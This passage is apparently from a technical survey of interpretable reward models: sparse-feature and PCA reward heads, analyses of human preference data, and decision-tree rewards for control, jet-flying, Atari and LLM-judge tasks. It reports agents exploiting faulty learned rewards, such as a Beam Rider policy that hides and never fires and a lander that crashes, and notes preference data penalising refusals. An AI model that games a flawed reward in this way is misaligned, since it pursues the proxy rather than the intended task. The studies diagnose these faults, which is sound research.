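The SARM built from the lower half of the 8-billion-parameter Llama scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2. An ordinary Skywork reward model with the full 8 billion parameters, trained on the same preference data, scored 71.8. GPT-4.1, prompted as a judge, scored 72.3, an 8-billion-parameter version of QRM scored 70.7, and ArmoRM scored 66.5. Most of SARM's lead over the Skywork model came from questions with several equally good answers, where it scored 79.6 compared with 71.7. It scored lower than the Skywork model on safety, 91.3 compared with 94.2.

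Zhang and colleagues call this the best score of all the models, but their table leaves out stronger ones, including the 27-billion-parameter QRM and Skywork's later scalar model.

Replacing the trained encoder with a random layer of the same size cut the score from 73.6 to 68.4, so the first stage of training helps. Training the autoencoder on every token instead of sentence ends gave 71.5. Zhang and colleagues do not include a test with an ordinary scalar head on the same middle layer, so their results don't show whether the sparse features lower or raise the score.

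### Directions that are harder to name

*SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses sparse autoencoders that other researchers have already trained. It selects the 128 features that are active more often on preferred responses than on rejected ones, and the 128 with the opposite pattern. Each feature has a direction in the language model's internal state, and SparseRM measures how far the state points along each of the 256 directions. A small network with 512 hidden units turns these measurements into a reward. SparseRM therefore takes little compute to train, but no feature has a fixed weight that a person could read.

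Liu and colleagues tested the small network with other inputs. The figures are percentages of preference pairs ranked correctly, with Gemma 2 9B as the language model.

| Input | Safety | Adversarial prompts | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 selected directions | 94.4 | 90.2 | 93.6 |
| Random directions | 93.0 | 88.0 | 90.7 |
| Activations of the selected features | 92.4 | 88.4 | 91.4 |
| Whole internal state | 94.7 | 90.3 | 93.6 |

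Random directions have no particular meaning, yet their accuracy came within three points of that of the selected ones, so high accuracy is weak evidence that the features inside a reward model mean anything. Liu and colleagues also used SparseRM to filter the preference pairs on which they trained a policy. That policy scored 79.9% on safety, compared with 78.7% when they filtered with the whole internal state. They think the sparse directions work better on new kinds of text, but on 1,000 test items a gap this small could be chance.

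Principal component analysis, an older method, finds the directions along which data vary most. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, apply it to 550,000 preference pairs. They subtract the internal state for the rejected response from the state for the preferred one and turn each principal direction of these differences into a head. A 2-billion-parameter Gemma reward model yields 2,048 heads.

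Some heads predicted particular preferences well. Head 9 chose the better response for humour 96.4% of the time, compared with 69.0% for an ordinary head trained on the same data. But head 9 also tied for best on user-friendliness, so "humour" would be too narrow a name for it. Luo and colleagues chose these heads by testing 100 of them on the benchmark itself, which somewhat inflates their scores. They acknowledge that they did not examine the heads individually.

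They also combined the heads, using five example pairs to set the weights for each attribute. With the Gemma model, average accuracy was 90.0% for principal components, 84.8% for one set of random heads and 71.4% for the ordinary head. Much of the gain came from having many heads to choose from.

### Reading preference data before training

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) uses sparse features to describe a preference dataset before anyone trains a reward model on it. An embedding model turns each response in a pair into 1,536 numbers, and the method subtracts response B's numbers from response A's. A sparse autoencoder then describes the difference with only 32 features, about four of them active for any pair. A feature's activation is positive when A has more of some quality and negative when B does.

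Movva and colleagues test whether each name fits its feature, a check that SARM's naming procedure lacks. GPT-5 proposes five candidate names for a feature, each based on a different set of five response pairs with large activations. For each candidate, a smaller model reads 300 other pairs and marks which response shows the named quality more. The correlation between these marks and the activations is the name's fidelity. Movva and colleagues keep the name with the highest fidelity, and they drop the feature if that fidelity is not statistically significant.

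Across seven datasets, an average of 19.6 of the 32 features passed. With principal components in place of the autoencoder, only 4.9 passed, which is the most direct evidence that sparse features are easier to name. But with 300 pairs, passing requires a correlation of only about 0.18, and the average fidelity was 0.33, so many names describe their features only loosely.

Movva and colleagues also had three outside researchers rate the 47 most predictive names. The researchers judged all 47 clear and 41 helpful, but a clear name can still be inaccurate. In one dataset, annotators had explained their choices in writing. A language model classified 60.4% of these explanations as mentioning at least one of the pair's four active features, compared with 33.3% for four random inactive features.

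To find out what the annotators preferred, Movva and colleagues fitted a logistic regression for each feature:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(α + β · z + γ · difference in length)

Here σ is the logistic function, and the last term keeps a feature from getting credit for length alone. Predicting preferences from all the features together gave an average AUC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a fine-tuned reward model. The features captured about two thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing. The share was 93% on LMArena, a site where users vote between two models' answers, but only 30% on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless conversations. These figures exclude questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding. An earlier version of the work, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, found that five to ten concepts carried much of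 the signal available in the embeddings.

Several of the preferences would be bad to train on. On LMArena, refusing a request lowered a response's win rate by 31 percentage points. Movva and colleagues read the pairs with the largest activations and found correct refusals of toxic requests that had lost to unsafe answers. In HH-RLHF, expressing uncertainty or deflecting the question lowered the win rate by 14 points, a preference that could teach a model to be overconfident.

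In a third dataset, Community Alignment, answers that emphasised environmental sustainability did 34 points worse, although three quarters of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. In one pair, for example, the user had asked for stylish outfits for a formal event, and the losing answer recommended renting or buying second-hand for the sake of the environment. Annotators probably disliked this advice because it was irrelevant, but a reward model could learn to penalise sustainability even where it matters.

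Movva and colleagues corrected the naturally occurring fault in LMArena. They swapped the preferred and rejected labels on the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, then trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama reward model. Its accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench 2 rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing gives 25%, and its other scores stayed within the margin of error. Recalculating LMArena's rankings with the swapped labels moved 16 of 30 language models by at least 50 points on Elo, the site's rating scale.

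An accuracy of 46.2% is still poor, and Movva and colleagues did not train a policy against the corrected reward model. Swapping labels to favour refusals could also encourage needless refusals, which OpenAI found in a policy trained on human safety labels. And because the method analyses the data instead of the reward model, it can miss other things the reward model learns, which make up most of the signal on HH-RLHF.

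## Decision trees grown from comparisons of behaviour

Sparse features have no names until someone studies them, but inputs in a control task often have clear meanings from the start, such as a plane's altitude or a car's distance to its goal. Bewley and Lecue (2022), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, used a decision tree to turn such measurements into a reward, with a fixed reward at each leaf.

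A small tree for flying might test whether the plane's altitude is below 50. If it is, the reward is 0.1. Otherwise the tree tests whether another plane is within a distance of 40, and the reward is 1.2 if it is and 0.7 if not. A person can check these two tests and three rewards by hand. Learning them from preference pairs is difficult, and Bewley and colleagues later refined the algorithm that does this.

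### Growing a tree in four stages

Neural reward models learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes to the weights in the direction that reduces the error. This does not work for threshold tests, because moving a threshold from 50 to 50.01 usually sends no time step to a different leaf, so the error stays the same and the gradient is zero. Researchers can train softened trees by gradient descent, but Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2023), in *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour*, object that the tests in such trees mix several features and are much harder to read. Their algorithm instead splits the problem into four simpler ones.

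The method first estimates one return for each whole trajectory, ignoring individual time steps. It chooses the returns that make the preference labels most probable under the Bradley-Terry model. Bewley and Lecue had avoided that model because a single mistaken label could reorder the whole ranking, but Bewley and colleagues found that the choice of model made little difference in the refined version.

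The algorithm then rescales the returns and shifts them so that they are all positive or all negative. The sign matters when the agent can end an episode early, because positive rewards encourage it to keep going and negative ones encourage it to finish. The team used negative rewards for a landing task, in which reaching the runway ends the episode.

The next stage turns returns into leaf rewards. The labels do not reveal which steps made a trajectory good, so the algorithm spreads each return evenly over the steps. A leaf's reward is the average share of the steps that fall into it:

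reward of a leaf = Σᵢ nᵢ · (gᵢ / Tᵢ) / Σᵢ nᵢ

Here gᵢ is the estimated return of trajectory i, Tᵢ is its length and nᵢ is the number of its steps in the leaf. Suppose trajectories A and B both last 10 steps, with returns of 10 and 4. Each step then has a share of 1.0 in A and 0.4 in B.

| | Steps of A | Steps of B | Leaf reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf 1 | 2 | 8 | (2 × 1.0 + 8 × 0.4) / 10 = 0.52 |
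| Leaf 2 | 8 | 2 | (8 × 1.0 + 2 × 0.4) / 10 = 0.88 |

The leaf rewards add up to a return of 8.08 for A and 5.92 for B. The order is right, but the gap has shrunk from 6 to 2.16 because each leaf contains steps from both trajectories.

Leaf rewards of 0.2 and 1.2 would reproduce the returns of 10 and 4 exactly. Bewley and Lecue tried to fit leaf rewards this way, by least squares, but the results were brittle because a leaf could get an extreme reward when one unusually good or bad trajectory had spent a single step there. They also tried TrueSkill, Microsoft's method for rating video-game players, with leaves as players and trajectories as teams. It gave plausible rewards but would have needed seconds to evaluate each possible split, far too slow for growing a tree.

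The tree starts as a single leaf. The algorithm considers splitting every leaf on every feature, at every threshold between two observed values, and makes the split that scores best. The original version chose the split that most reduced variance, so that the steps within each leaf had similar shares. The refined version chooses the split that results in the fewest wrongly predicted preferences.

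These rules can disagree. Suppose three 10-step trajectories have returns of 10, 9 and 1, and we have a preference label for each of the three pairs. One split puts the worst trajectory's steps in one leaf and all the other steps in the other. Both leaves are nearly uniform, so this split scores better under the variance rule. But the tree gives the two best trajectories the same return, so it cannot predict which of them people preferred. Another split sends the best trajectory's steps to one leaf, the worst one's to the other, and half of the middle one's to each. The leaves are much more mixed, but the predicted returns are 9.7, 6.7 and 3.7, so the tree predicts all three preferences correctly.

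Splitting stops when no single split reduces the number of errors or when the tree reaches 100 leaves. The search is greedy, so it can miss a pair of splits that would help only in combination.

Finally, the algorithm prunes the tree. It removes one test at a time, always the one whose removal adds the fewest errors, until a single leaf remains. From the resulting sequence of trees, it picks the one with the lowest sum of errors and a size penalty, which Bewley and colleagues set at 0.005 per leaf. If errors count as a share of all labels, as in their plots, an extra leaf is worth keeping only if it reduces errors by at least 5 per 1,000 labels.

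The tree and the policy can learn together. After each episode, the person compares the new trajectory with a few earlier ones, the algorithm updates the tree, and the policy trains on the updated reward. The original version kept growing and pruning the existing tree, but poor early splits tended to persist. The refined version regrows the tree from scratch at each update. This makes changes between trees harder to follow, although the rules usually stabilise as comparisons accumulate.

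### Credit for passing through

Spreading a return evenly over steps can assign reward to a state that did not contribute to the return. Suppose leaf 2 in the example covers a corridor and the goal at its end, and people preferred A because its last step reached the goal. Each of A's seven steps in the corridor gets the same share as the step at the goal. A policy that stays in the corridor for 10 steps would receive 8.8, more than A's 8.08, without reaching the goal.

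Splitting the leaf hardly helps, because the goal would get 1.0 and the corridor would get (7 × 1.0 + 2 × 0.4) / 9, or about 0.87. The algorithm needs a counterexample, such as another trajectory that stays in the corridor for 10 steps and has an estimated return of 0. Adding it would lower the corridor's reward to 7.8 / 19, or about 0.41.

Causal confusion occurs when a reward model rewards something that accompanies success but does not cause it. It caused several of the faults that Bewley and Lecue found in their own trees.

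### Faults in the early trees

Bewley and Lecue tested reward trees on four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, landing a spacecraft, crossing a maze to reach food while avoiding lava, and driving a car around obstacles to a goal. Each experiment used 600 to 620 labels, which would take one person about an hour. Some labels came from a program that compared trajectories by the task's standard reward function. Others came from a survey of 62 people, who each compared 10 pairs of videos per task. The videos showed an agent learning each task from the standard reward.

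With the survey labels, the method worked for the pendulum and the spacecraft but failed for the maze and the car. Some of the trained cars reached the goal, while others just drove straight ahead. The reason was visible in the tree, which correctly rewarded being close to the goal but, farther away, penalised leaving a narrow strip along the car's starting direction. Inside that strip, it rewarded the car for facing more than about 124 degrees away from the goal.

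Both rules reflected patterns in the videos. The car always started facing right and reached its goal more easily when the goal was to the right, so in most successful episodes it drove straight ahead. In many of those episodes it also turned away from the goal for a while to get around an obstacle. In many unsuccessful episodes it drove directly at the goal and got stuck against an obstacle until the episode ended. As a result, most steps spent facing the goal from a distance belonged to bad trajectories.

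A test for touching an obstacle would have been a better rule, and that feature was available. Bewley and Lecue could not fully explain why the algorithm did not use it, and they found no convincing reason for one of the other splits on the car's direction. No one had introduced these faults deliberately. They recommend more balanced data or labelling during training, but do not report a repaired tree for the survey labels.

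When the program labelled pairs from the same recordings, the resulting cars did as well as the agent in the videos, so the videos cannot fully explain the failure. People's judgements are noisier than the program's, and the survey picked its pairs at random, while in the other experiment the algorithm chose which pairs to label. Either difference could have contributed.

In the maze, the survey tree gave a large reward to the entire upper third, which contains the food. The policy solved most of the maze, but the reward gave it no incentive to go on to the food. Most recorded trajectories that got that far had continued to the food, so the data contained little evidence that the last stretch mattered. This is the same problem as in the corridor example. It was also an unplanned fault that the paper diagnoses without repairing the survey tree.

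Two other faults did lead to a change. One of the two researchers labelled trajectories while a policy was training, and the team froze the reward after 100 episodes. The policy then kept improving on the learned reward but got worse on the standard one. In the maze, the tree's highest-reward leaf extended beyond the food, so the policy sometimes stopped short. For the spacecraft, the tree gave a high reward for being near the ground at any vertical speed, and the policy crashed.

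They repeated both experiments but spread the same number of labels over more of the training, 300 episodes for the maze and 190 for the spacecraft. The best leaf in the new maze tree lay inside the food region. The new spacecraft tree penalised descending faster than 0.55 and rewarded slower descents. Both policies then performed nearly as well as agents trained on the standard reward.

This is a useful example of finding a fault, changing the training and getting a better policy, but there was only one run before the change and one after it for each task. The spacecraft trained for only 10 more episodes after the second freeze, compared with 100 after the first, so its performance had less time to decline. Also, a drop in the standard reward was the first sign of a fault, and the trees were then used to identify it. In a real application there may be no standard reward, and someone would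 have to notice the fault in the tree or in the policy's behaviour.

Reading them also showed that none of the trees learned from people tested the agent's actions. They all rewarded the agent for where it was or how it was moving, regardless of the controls it used. Bewley and Lecue are cautious about generalising from this, but it fits earlier evidence that people who teach agents think mainly in terms of states.

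### Flying simulated jets

Bewley and colleagues then took on a harder problem, flying a fast jet. Experienced pilots recognise good flying when they see it but may struggle to put the rules into words, so comparisons are an attractive source of data. The team used three short tasks in a simplified simulator. In Follow, the jet turns around and flies in formation with another plane. In Chase, it pursues an erratically moving plane, keeping that plane in sight while staying above an altitude of 50. In Land, it approaches a runway.

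The preferences came from a program instead of pilots. The team wrote a reward function for each task, and the program preferred whichever trajectory scored higher on it, so the team could compare each learned reward with the true one. Each run used 1,000 labels on 200 trajectories, and the final trees had roughly 20 leaves.

The agent chose its actions by planning 10 steps ahead with neural networks that predict the jet's motion. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent needed about 250 times as many episodes to do as well on Follow. That would have taken nine hours, and a human labeller would have spent most of that time waiting.

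The main measure was the regret ratio. It is 0 if the agent flies as well with the learned reward as it does with the true one, and 1 if it flies as badly as an agent that acts at random. These are the medians over 10 runs:

| Task | Neural network | Tree, split by wrong preferences | Tree, split by variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | 0.000 | 0.120 | 0.284 |
| Chase | −0.030 | 0.040 | 0.126 |
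| Land | 0.014 | 0.050 | 0.062 |

A negative ratio means the agent flew better with the learned reward than with the true one. The team suggests that a learned reward can guide the agent better along the way, which seems plausible for a planner that looks only 10 steps ahead.

The networks did best on every task, but the trees were not far behind, and splitting by wrong preferences beat splitting by variance each time. With the best tree split by wrong preferences, the Chase agent went below the altitude limit in only 8 of 500 flights. The best variance-based tree had not learned the limit precisely, and some of the agents that used it flew low and failed to catch up with the other plane.

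On Follow and Land, the newer trees predicted the preference labels more accurately than the networks did, but the agents trained on them flew worse. Predicting a preference only requires ranking two whole trajectories correctly, whereas an agent also needs to know which small change of course would help. It can't learn this from a tree while the jet stays within one leaf, because the reward is the same throughout the leaf.

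Cutting the labels to 250 or the trajectories to 50 caused no major drop in performance for either kind of reward model, and about 20% of the labels could be wrong before performance fell significantly. The team also tested a biased labeller that gave too much weight to the end of each flight. The networks usually performed better than the trees, but the gap tended to narrow as the data got worse. These tests used five runs per setting and artificial mistakes, whereas real pilots might make more systematic errors, such as overlooking the same problem every time.

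### Reading the Chase tree

Bewley and colleagues examined their best Chase tree in detail. It had 17 leaves, and they could compare it with the true reward:

reward = −(|distance − 20| + 10 × sight error + 5 × roll + 100 if altitude is below 50)

The tree learned the altitude limit of 50 and gave a low reward below it. Its reward also varied in broadly the right direction with distance, roll and sight error, which is the angle between the jet's nose and the other plane.

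However, the tree had not learned the ideal distance of 20. Its lowest threshold for distance was 43.3, so no test distinguished between a plane at a distance of 40, one at 20 and one about to collide. The team suspects that too few of the labels depended on such differences, and suggests letting the algorithm choose which pairs to compare. The tree also tested features that are absent from the true reward, such as whether the jet was falling behind. This is technically a mistake, but it may help the agent by giving it a signal before the distance grows.

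Leaf 13 was stranger because it gave a high reward to a state in which the other plane was more than 73 away. The leaf contained a single time step, which came from the eighth-best of the 200 trajectories. The credit rule gives a leaf with only one step the full average reward of that step's trajectory, however bad the step itself was.

Because every leaf reward is an average over known steps, the team could also trace a correct rule back to its evidence. The leaf for flying too low held 30 steps from four trajectories. In 49 of the labelled pairs, one trajectory entered this leaf and the other visited the neighbouring leaf instead, and the labels always favoured the second. An engineer who doubted the altitude rule could watch those flights and decide whether the judgements were sound. A neural reward model provides no comparably direct way to trace a reward to the labels behind it.

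The tree can also explain individual flights. In one of the rare flights that broke the altitude limit, the reward rose over the first 16 steps as the jet closed in, then fell sharply when the jet dropped below an altitude of 50. Bewley and colleagues suggest in the 2023 paper that trainee pilots could use such explanations to understand their scores.

None of the faults in the Chase tree had been planted. The team did not correct them, so we don't know whether doing so would have improved the flying. There was little room for improvement, since agents using this tree already did slightly better than those using the true reward. Having the true reward made the faults easy to spot. If the labels had come from pilots instead, a reader would have needed to know enough about flying to notice that no rule discourages getting too close.

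### Trees compared with linear rewards

The 2023 paper presents trees as a compromise between neural networks, which are accurate but unreadable, and linear rewards, which are easy to read but too limited for complex tasks. Neither aircraft paper tested a linear reward, so only the comparison with neural networks comes from experiments.

That omission matters most for Follow, where the true reward is itself linear:

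reward = −(distance + 0.05 × closing speed + 10 × tilt error)

The tilt error is the angle between the upward directions of the two planes. All three quantities were among the features available to the tree, so a linear reward could have matched the true one exactly with three weights. The tree did worst on this task relative to the network. For Chase, a linear reward over the same features could not represent the ideal distance of 20 or the sudden penalty below 50, so a tree has a clearer advantage over a linear reward there. Bewley and colleagues suggest that the gap between trees and networks shrinks as the true reward gets more complex, but three tasks are too few to establish this.

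A tree needs many leaves to approximate a reward that changes steadily, because each leaf has a constant reward. Suppose the reward falls by 1 for each unit of distance from 0 to 100. A leaf that covers 10 units is wrong by up to 5, so keeping the error that small takes 10 leaves. If the reward also depends on a second quantity in the same way, the tree needs up to 100 leaves, since it has to repeat the tests on one quantity within every interval of the other. A third quantity would raise this to 1,000, while the linear reward would need only one more weight.

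### Features and tree size

A reward tree can only test features that people supply. For the aircraft tasks, engineers helped the team turn 78 raw numbers per step into 30 features such as distance, roll angle and g-force. The true rewards used only quantities on that list, so the algorithm was never tested with a relevant feature missing. A real pilot may care about something nobody thought to measure, which the tree could only approximate from other features or leave out. *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?* uses trees trained by gradient descent partly to avoid this dependence on hand-made features.

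Good features also keep trees small. Each test uses one feature, so every leaf covers a box-shaped region. In the maze, the food occupied the square where both coordinates are at least 8, and one tree put the boundaries of its best leaf at 7.95 and 8.06. If the food had occupied a circle, the tree would have needed many small boxes to approximate the edge. With a feature for the distance to the centre, it would have needed only one test. Such a feature makes the tree easier to read, but the knowledge behind it comes from the engineers, not from the preference labels.

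The 17-leaf Chase tree has 16 tests, which fit on a page. A tree at the algorithm's limit of 100 leaves would have 99. Checking, for example, whether more roll always lowers the reward could then require comparing leaves in many branches, because a feature can raise the reward in one branch and lower it in another.

The size penalty lets engineers trade accuracy for a smaller tree. Bewley and Lecue found that the final tree was sometimes quite sensitive to this penalty, but neither they nor the later papers tuned it for each task. Bewley and colleagues describe trees with about 20 leaves as readily interpretable, but they did not test this on readers. Bewley's 2024 doctoral thesis, *Tree Models for Interpretable Agents*, lists thorough user evaluations in real domains and better tree-learning algorithms as future work.

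## Decision trees for images and text

The aircraft trees depended on engineers who had already turned each time step into 30 named features. A game screen or a paragraph of text comes with no such list. A reader learns nothing from a test like "is pixel 3,412 brighter than 0.5?", and shifting the picture slightly can change the answer. To avoid such tests, researchers have either given each node of the tree a small learned filter that covers the whole image, or had a neural network rate a text on a few named attributes and then grown the tree on those ratings.

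### Nodes that route softly

Akansha Kalra and Daniel Brown use learned filters in *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?* (2024). A node in their differentiable decision tree sends an input x to the left with probability

p(x) = σ(β · (w · x + b))

and otherwise to the right. Here σ is the logistic function, w has one weight for each pixel, b shifts the threshold and β sets how sharp the decision is. If w · x + b is 2.2 and β is 1, the input goes left with probability 0.90. A small change to any weight changes this probability slightly, so gradient descent can train the whole tree at once, which it cannot do with ordinary threshold tests.

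Each leaf has a learned reward between a minimum and a maximum that the designer chooses. The probability of reaching a leaf is the product of the probabilities along its path. The soft reward is the average of the leaf rewards, weighted by those probabilities:

r(x) = Σ (probability of reaching the leaf) · (reward of the leaf)

Training adds up these rewards over each trajectory and fits them to preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry formula.

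Suppose a two-level tree should give an image of a digit a reward equal to that digit. The root sends an image of a handwritten 1 left with probability 0.9. The left node sends it left with probability 0.8, and the right node sends it left with probability 0.5.

| Path | Probability | Leaf reward | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, left | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | 1 | 0.72 |
| Left, right | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | 2 | 0.36 |
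| Right, left | 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Right, right | 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 | 3 | 0.15 |

The soft reward is 1.23. The hard reward is 1, the reward of the most probable leaf. Two decisions explain the hard reward, whereas the soft reward depends on all three nodes and all four leaves.

Even with the hard reward, which comes from the most probable leaf, a reader who follows the likelier branch at each node can end up at the wrong leaf. If the root sends an image left with probability 0.55 and the left node splits evenly, each left leaf has a probability of about 0.28. If the right node sends the image down one branch with probability 0.95, the leaf there has a probability of about 0.43 and sets the reward.

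### Balancing a pole

Kalra and Brown first tested their trees on CartPole, a task with no images, in which a cart slides along a track with a pole balanced on it. The true reward is 1 for each step on which the cart is within 2.4 units of the centre and the pole is within 12 degrees of upright. A program used this reward to label 2,000 pairs of trajectories from a random policy. The tree had three nodes and four leaves, and took only the cart's position and the pole's angle as inputs.

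The team then trained policies on the learned rewards and scored them with the true one, for a maximum of 200. These are averages over 10 runs:

| Reward used in training | Cart starts near the centre | Cart starts at the edge |
|---|---|---|
| Tree, soft | 190.9 | 8.8 |
| Tree, hard | 200.0 | 7.7 |
| Neural network | 156.3 | 20.7 |
| True reward | 200.0 | 172.0 |

From the usual start, the trees look perfect or nearly perfect. The network's average is low because three of its ten policies learned the task and then lost the ability. But when the team plotted each node's routing probability against position and angle, they could see that the tree was wrong. The nodes responded mostly to the angle, and none had a boundary near 2.4 units. The random policy usually dropped the pole long before the cart got that far, so the labels contained little evidence about position.

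Kalra and Brown call this silent misalignment, because the policy performs well under ordinary conditions even though the reward is wrong. Starting the cart at the edge exposed the fault. The neural reward had the same fault, but finding it there required training a policy and testing it from an unusual position. The team did not alter any labels to cause the fault, but they knew the data were lopsided and designed the second test to expose it. They did not correct the tree or train a policy on a corrected one.

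The tree's small size may also have contributed. The true reward covers a rectangle of positions and angles, which has four sides, but the tree's three linear nodes can draw only three straight boundaries. With hard outputs, this tree could not have represented the true rule even with perfect data. But the network made the same mistake without that limit, so the data are probably the main cause.

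### Reading filters for handwritten digits

The next test used a five-by-five grid with an image of a handwritten digit from 0 to 3 in each square. The digit was the true reward for visiting the square, but the reward model learned only from the pixels and preferences between paths. A larger version had a ten-by-ten grid and all ten digits.

Kalra and Brown read each node by starting with a blank image, switching each pixel on and off, and recording how much the routing probability changed. For a node with one weight per pixel, the result is essentially a picture of the weights. In the small tree, the root separated 1s and 2s from 0s and 3s, mainly by the pixels in the lower centre. One node below it separated 1s from 2s by the vertical stroke of the 1 and the curves of the 2. The other separated 0s from 3s by the left side of the 0 and the middle point of the 3. They also sorted the images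 by their probability of going left, so that a reader could compare the images with the highest and lowest probabilities.

The root's filter has no label such as "lower centre", so readers have to interpret the picture, and they can recognise the pattern partly because they already know what the digits look like. The pictures also got harder to read as the tree grew. In the tree for ten digits, which had four levels and 15 nodes, the root roughly separated upright shapes from round ones, but some digits, such as 2, 3, 4 and 8, took either branch depending on the handwriting. Kalra and Brown acknowledge that they could not tell exactly how this tree routed its inputs.

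The policies trained on these trees did well. The figures are percentages of the best possible policy's return, averaged over 100 grids.

| Reward | Digits 0 to 3 | Digits 0 to 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Tree, soft | 98.1 | 97.3 |
| Tree, hard | 95.3 | 92.9 |
| Neural network | 99.5 | 97.7 |
| Random policy | 7.6 | 7.9 |

The tree was more accurate and easier to understand when its leaves could give any reward between the minimum and maximum than when they chose from a fixed list, because each leaf came to represent one digit. On the small grid, the fixed-list leaves gave only rewards of 0 or 3, and the policies earned 71.7% of the best return.

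### Atari games

Kalra and Brown then moved on to two Atari games, Breakout and Beam Rider, in which each input is four video frames with 28,224 pixels in total. One weight per pixel is too crude for these images, so each node contained a small convolutional layer, which applies the same learned filters across the screen, followed by a weighted sum. Because a picture of the weights no longer works well here, the team looked at the game states that each node was most and least likely to send left. This method is closer to a post hoc explanation, since a reader has to guess from examples what a small neural network responds to.

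In Breakout, the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks and scores for every brick hit. The root of the tree separated screens with many missing bricks from screens with few, and the tree gave higher rewards when more bricks were missing. The team found no sign that the tree detected the ball hitting a brick. Missing bricks go with a good score, but they stay missing, so the tree keeps rewarding hits that happened long ago. Policies trained on this reward still learned to play to some extent, so this is another fault that could go unnoticed.

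The Beam Rider tree had a more harmful fault. It gave a reward of 1 when a shot seemed about to hit an enemy ship and 0 just after the hit, when the screen shows a yellow flash. The screen also flashes yellow when the player loses a life, and the tree apparently did not distinguish the two flashes. The trained policies moved to one side of the screen, stayed alive and never fired.

The behaviour only partly fits this interpretation of the tree. Avoiding yellow flashes would explain why a policy holds its fire, but the reward for shots about to hit should encourage firing. Policies trained on T-REX, an ordinary neural reward fitted to the same preference data, also hid at the side without firing, so the data may have caused the behaviour in both cases. Erasing the flash from some frames and checking whether the routing changed would have tested the interpretation directly, but Kalra and Brown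 do not report doing this. They had not planted either of the Atari faults and did not correct them. They argue that reading the tree reveals such faults before anyone trains a policy, which is not possible with T-REX.

### The trade-off between soft and hard rewards

A soft reward gives a policy more guidance than a hard one. Suppose one node leads to leaves worth 0 and 1, and better play gradually raises the probability of the leaf worth 1 from 0.1 to 0.4. The soft reward also rises from 0.1 to 0.4, so training can reinforce the improvement. The hard reward stays at 0 until the probability passes 0.5 and then jumps to 1. Kalra and Brown suspect that hard rewards are too sparse for complex games.

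Their Atari results support this only weakly. The table gives interquartile means over 10 runs, which leave out the best and worst quarters of the results. The team made the balanced trees after noticing that some leaves in its first trees were unreachable. The first Breakout tree had two such leaves, so only its root made any difference. For the balanced trees, the team added a penalty that is lowest when a node sends half of its inputs each way.

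| Reward used in training | Breakout | Beam Rider |
|---|---|---|
| First tree, soft | 12.8 | 94.9 |
| First tree, hard | 16.6 | 64.1 |
| Balanced tree, soft | 29.3 | 30.2 |
| Balanced tree, hard | 15.0 | 7.6 |
| Neural network (T-REX) | 48.9 | 254.9 |

The best tree for each game used soft rewards, but the first Breakout tree did better with hard ones. Balancing the tree helped in Breakout and hurt in Beam Rider. Results also varied greatly between runs. The balanced soft tree for Breakout has a plain average of 83.5, above T-REX's 58.3, because a few runs scored very high.

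On the digit grids, soft rewards beat hard ones by three to four percentage points, but on CartPole hard rewards did slightly better. Making the output readable therefore seems to sacrifice little performance on simple tasks, while its effect on the games is uncertain. The larger problem in the games is that both kinds of tree scored far below the neural network by interquartile mean.

If a designer trained a policy on the soft reward and showed people the hard one, the explanation would describe a different reward from the one used in training, which is the problem Rudin raises about approximations. Kalra and Brown suggest future work on repairing faulty trees with human feedback and on extending the method to reward models for language models.

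### Trees that predict which answer a judge prefers

Min Li applied decision trees to text in a January 2025 blog post, *Interpreting Language Model Preferences Through the Lens of Decision Trees*. The trees split on HelpSteer2's five ratings. Li first used them to compare how people and language models choose between two responses, and later built reward models from them.

The data were 2,448 pairs of responses rated by human annotators. Li asked 34 language models which response in each pair was better, then asked again with the order swapped and kept only the choices that stayed the same. No model was consistent on even 80% of the pairs, partly because the prompt did not allow ties. Thirteen were consistent on fewer than half, and Li dropped the models that were consistent on less than 20%.

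For each judge, Li subtracted the second response's ratings from the first's and grew a tree greedily on the five differences. Each tree was at most three tests deep, so it had at most eight leaves. Validation data suggested that this depth was a good balance between accuracy and readability. A leaf returns the share of its training pairs in which the judge chose the first response. For example, if the judge chose the first response in 34 of 40 pairs, the leaf returns 0.85.

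The trees for the human annotators and GPT-4o both tested helpfulness first, then correctness, then coherence, with slightly different thresholds. The tree for Llama 3.1 8B tested verbosity first and correctness only further down. Li also refitted each tree 100 times on resampled data and averaged how much each attribute contributed. Models that agreed with the annotators most, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, relied mainly on helpfulness and correctness. Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B, which agreed with the annotators least, relied heavily on verbosity and gave helpfulness little weight.

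Models from the same family tended to make similar choices. The Mistral models formed one cluster and the Qwen models another. Size mattered more in the Llama 3 family, where the 3- and 8-billion-parameter models resembled each other but differed clearly from the 70- and 405-billion-parameter models. All of these models are old now, so the findings may not hold for current ones.

The trees explain the judges' choices after the fact. None of the language models were given the ratings, and a tree shows only which ratings predict a judge's choices. Llama 3.1 8B may respond to something that tends to come with detail, such as headings or lists, rather than to detail itself. The order of the tests can also mislead, because helpfulness and correctness ratings are so strongly correlated that either could plausibly come first, and a small change in the data might swap them. The verbosity result is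 more convincing, because verbosity ratings are nearly independent of helpfulness. Nobody had planted the preference for verbose answers, and Li did not try to correct it or train a policy with that judge.

*Multi-Domain Explainability of Preferences* (Calderon, Ein-Dor and Reichart, 2025) studies the same question without fixed attributes. A language model proposes concepts that distinguish chosen from rejected responses, and a readable regression relates those concepts to the preferences. This method can find qualities that HelpSteer2's five ratings miss, but it replaces human ratings with a language model's.

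### A tree as the last step of a reward model

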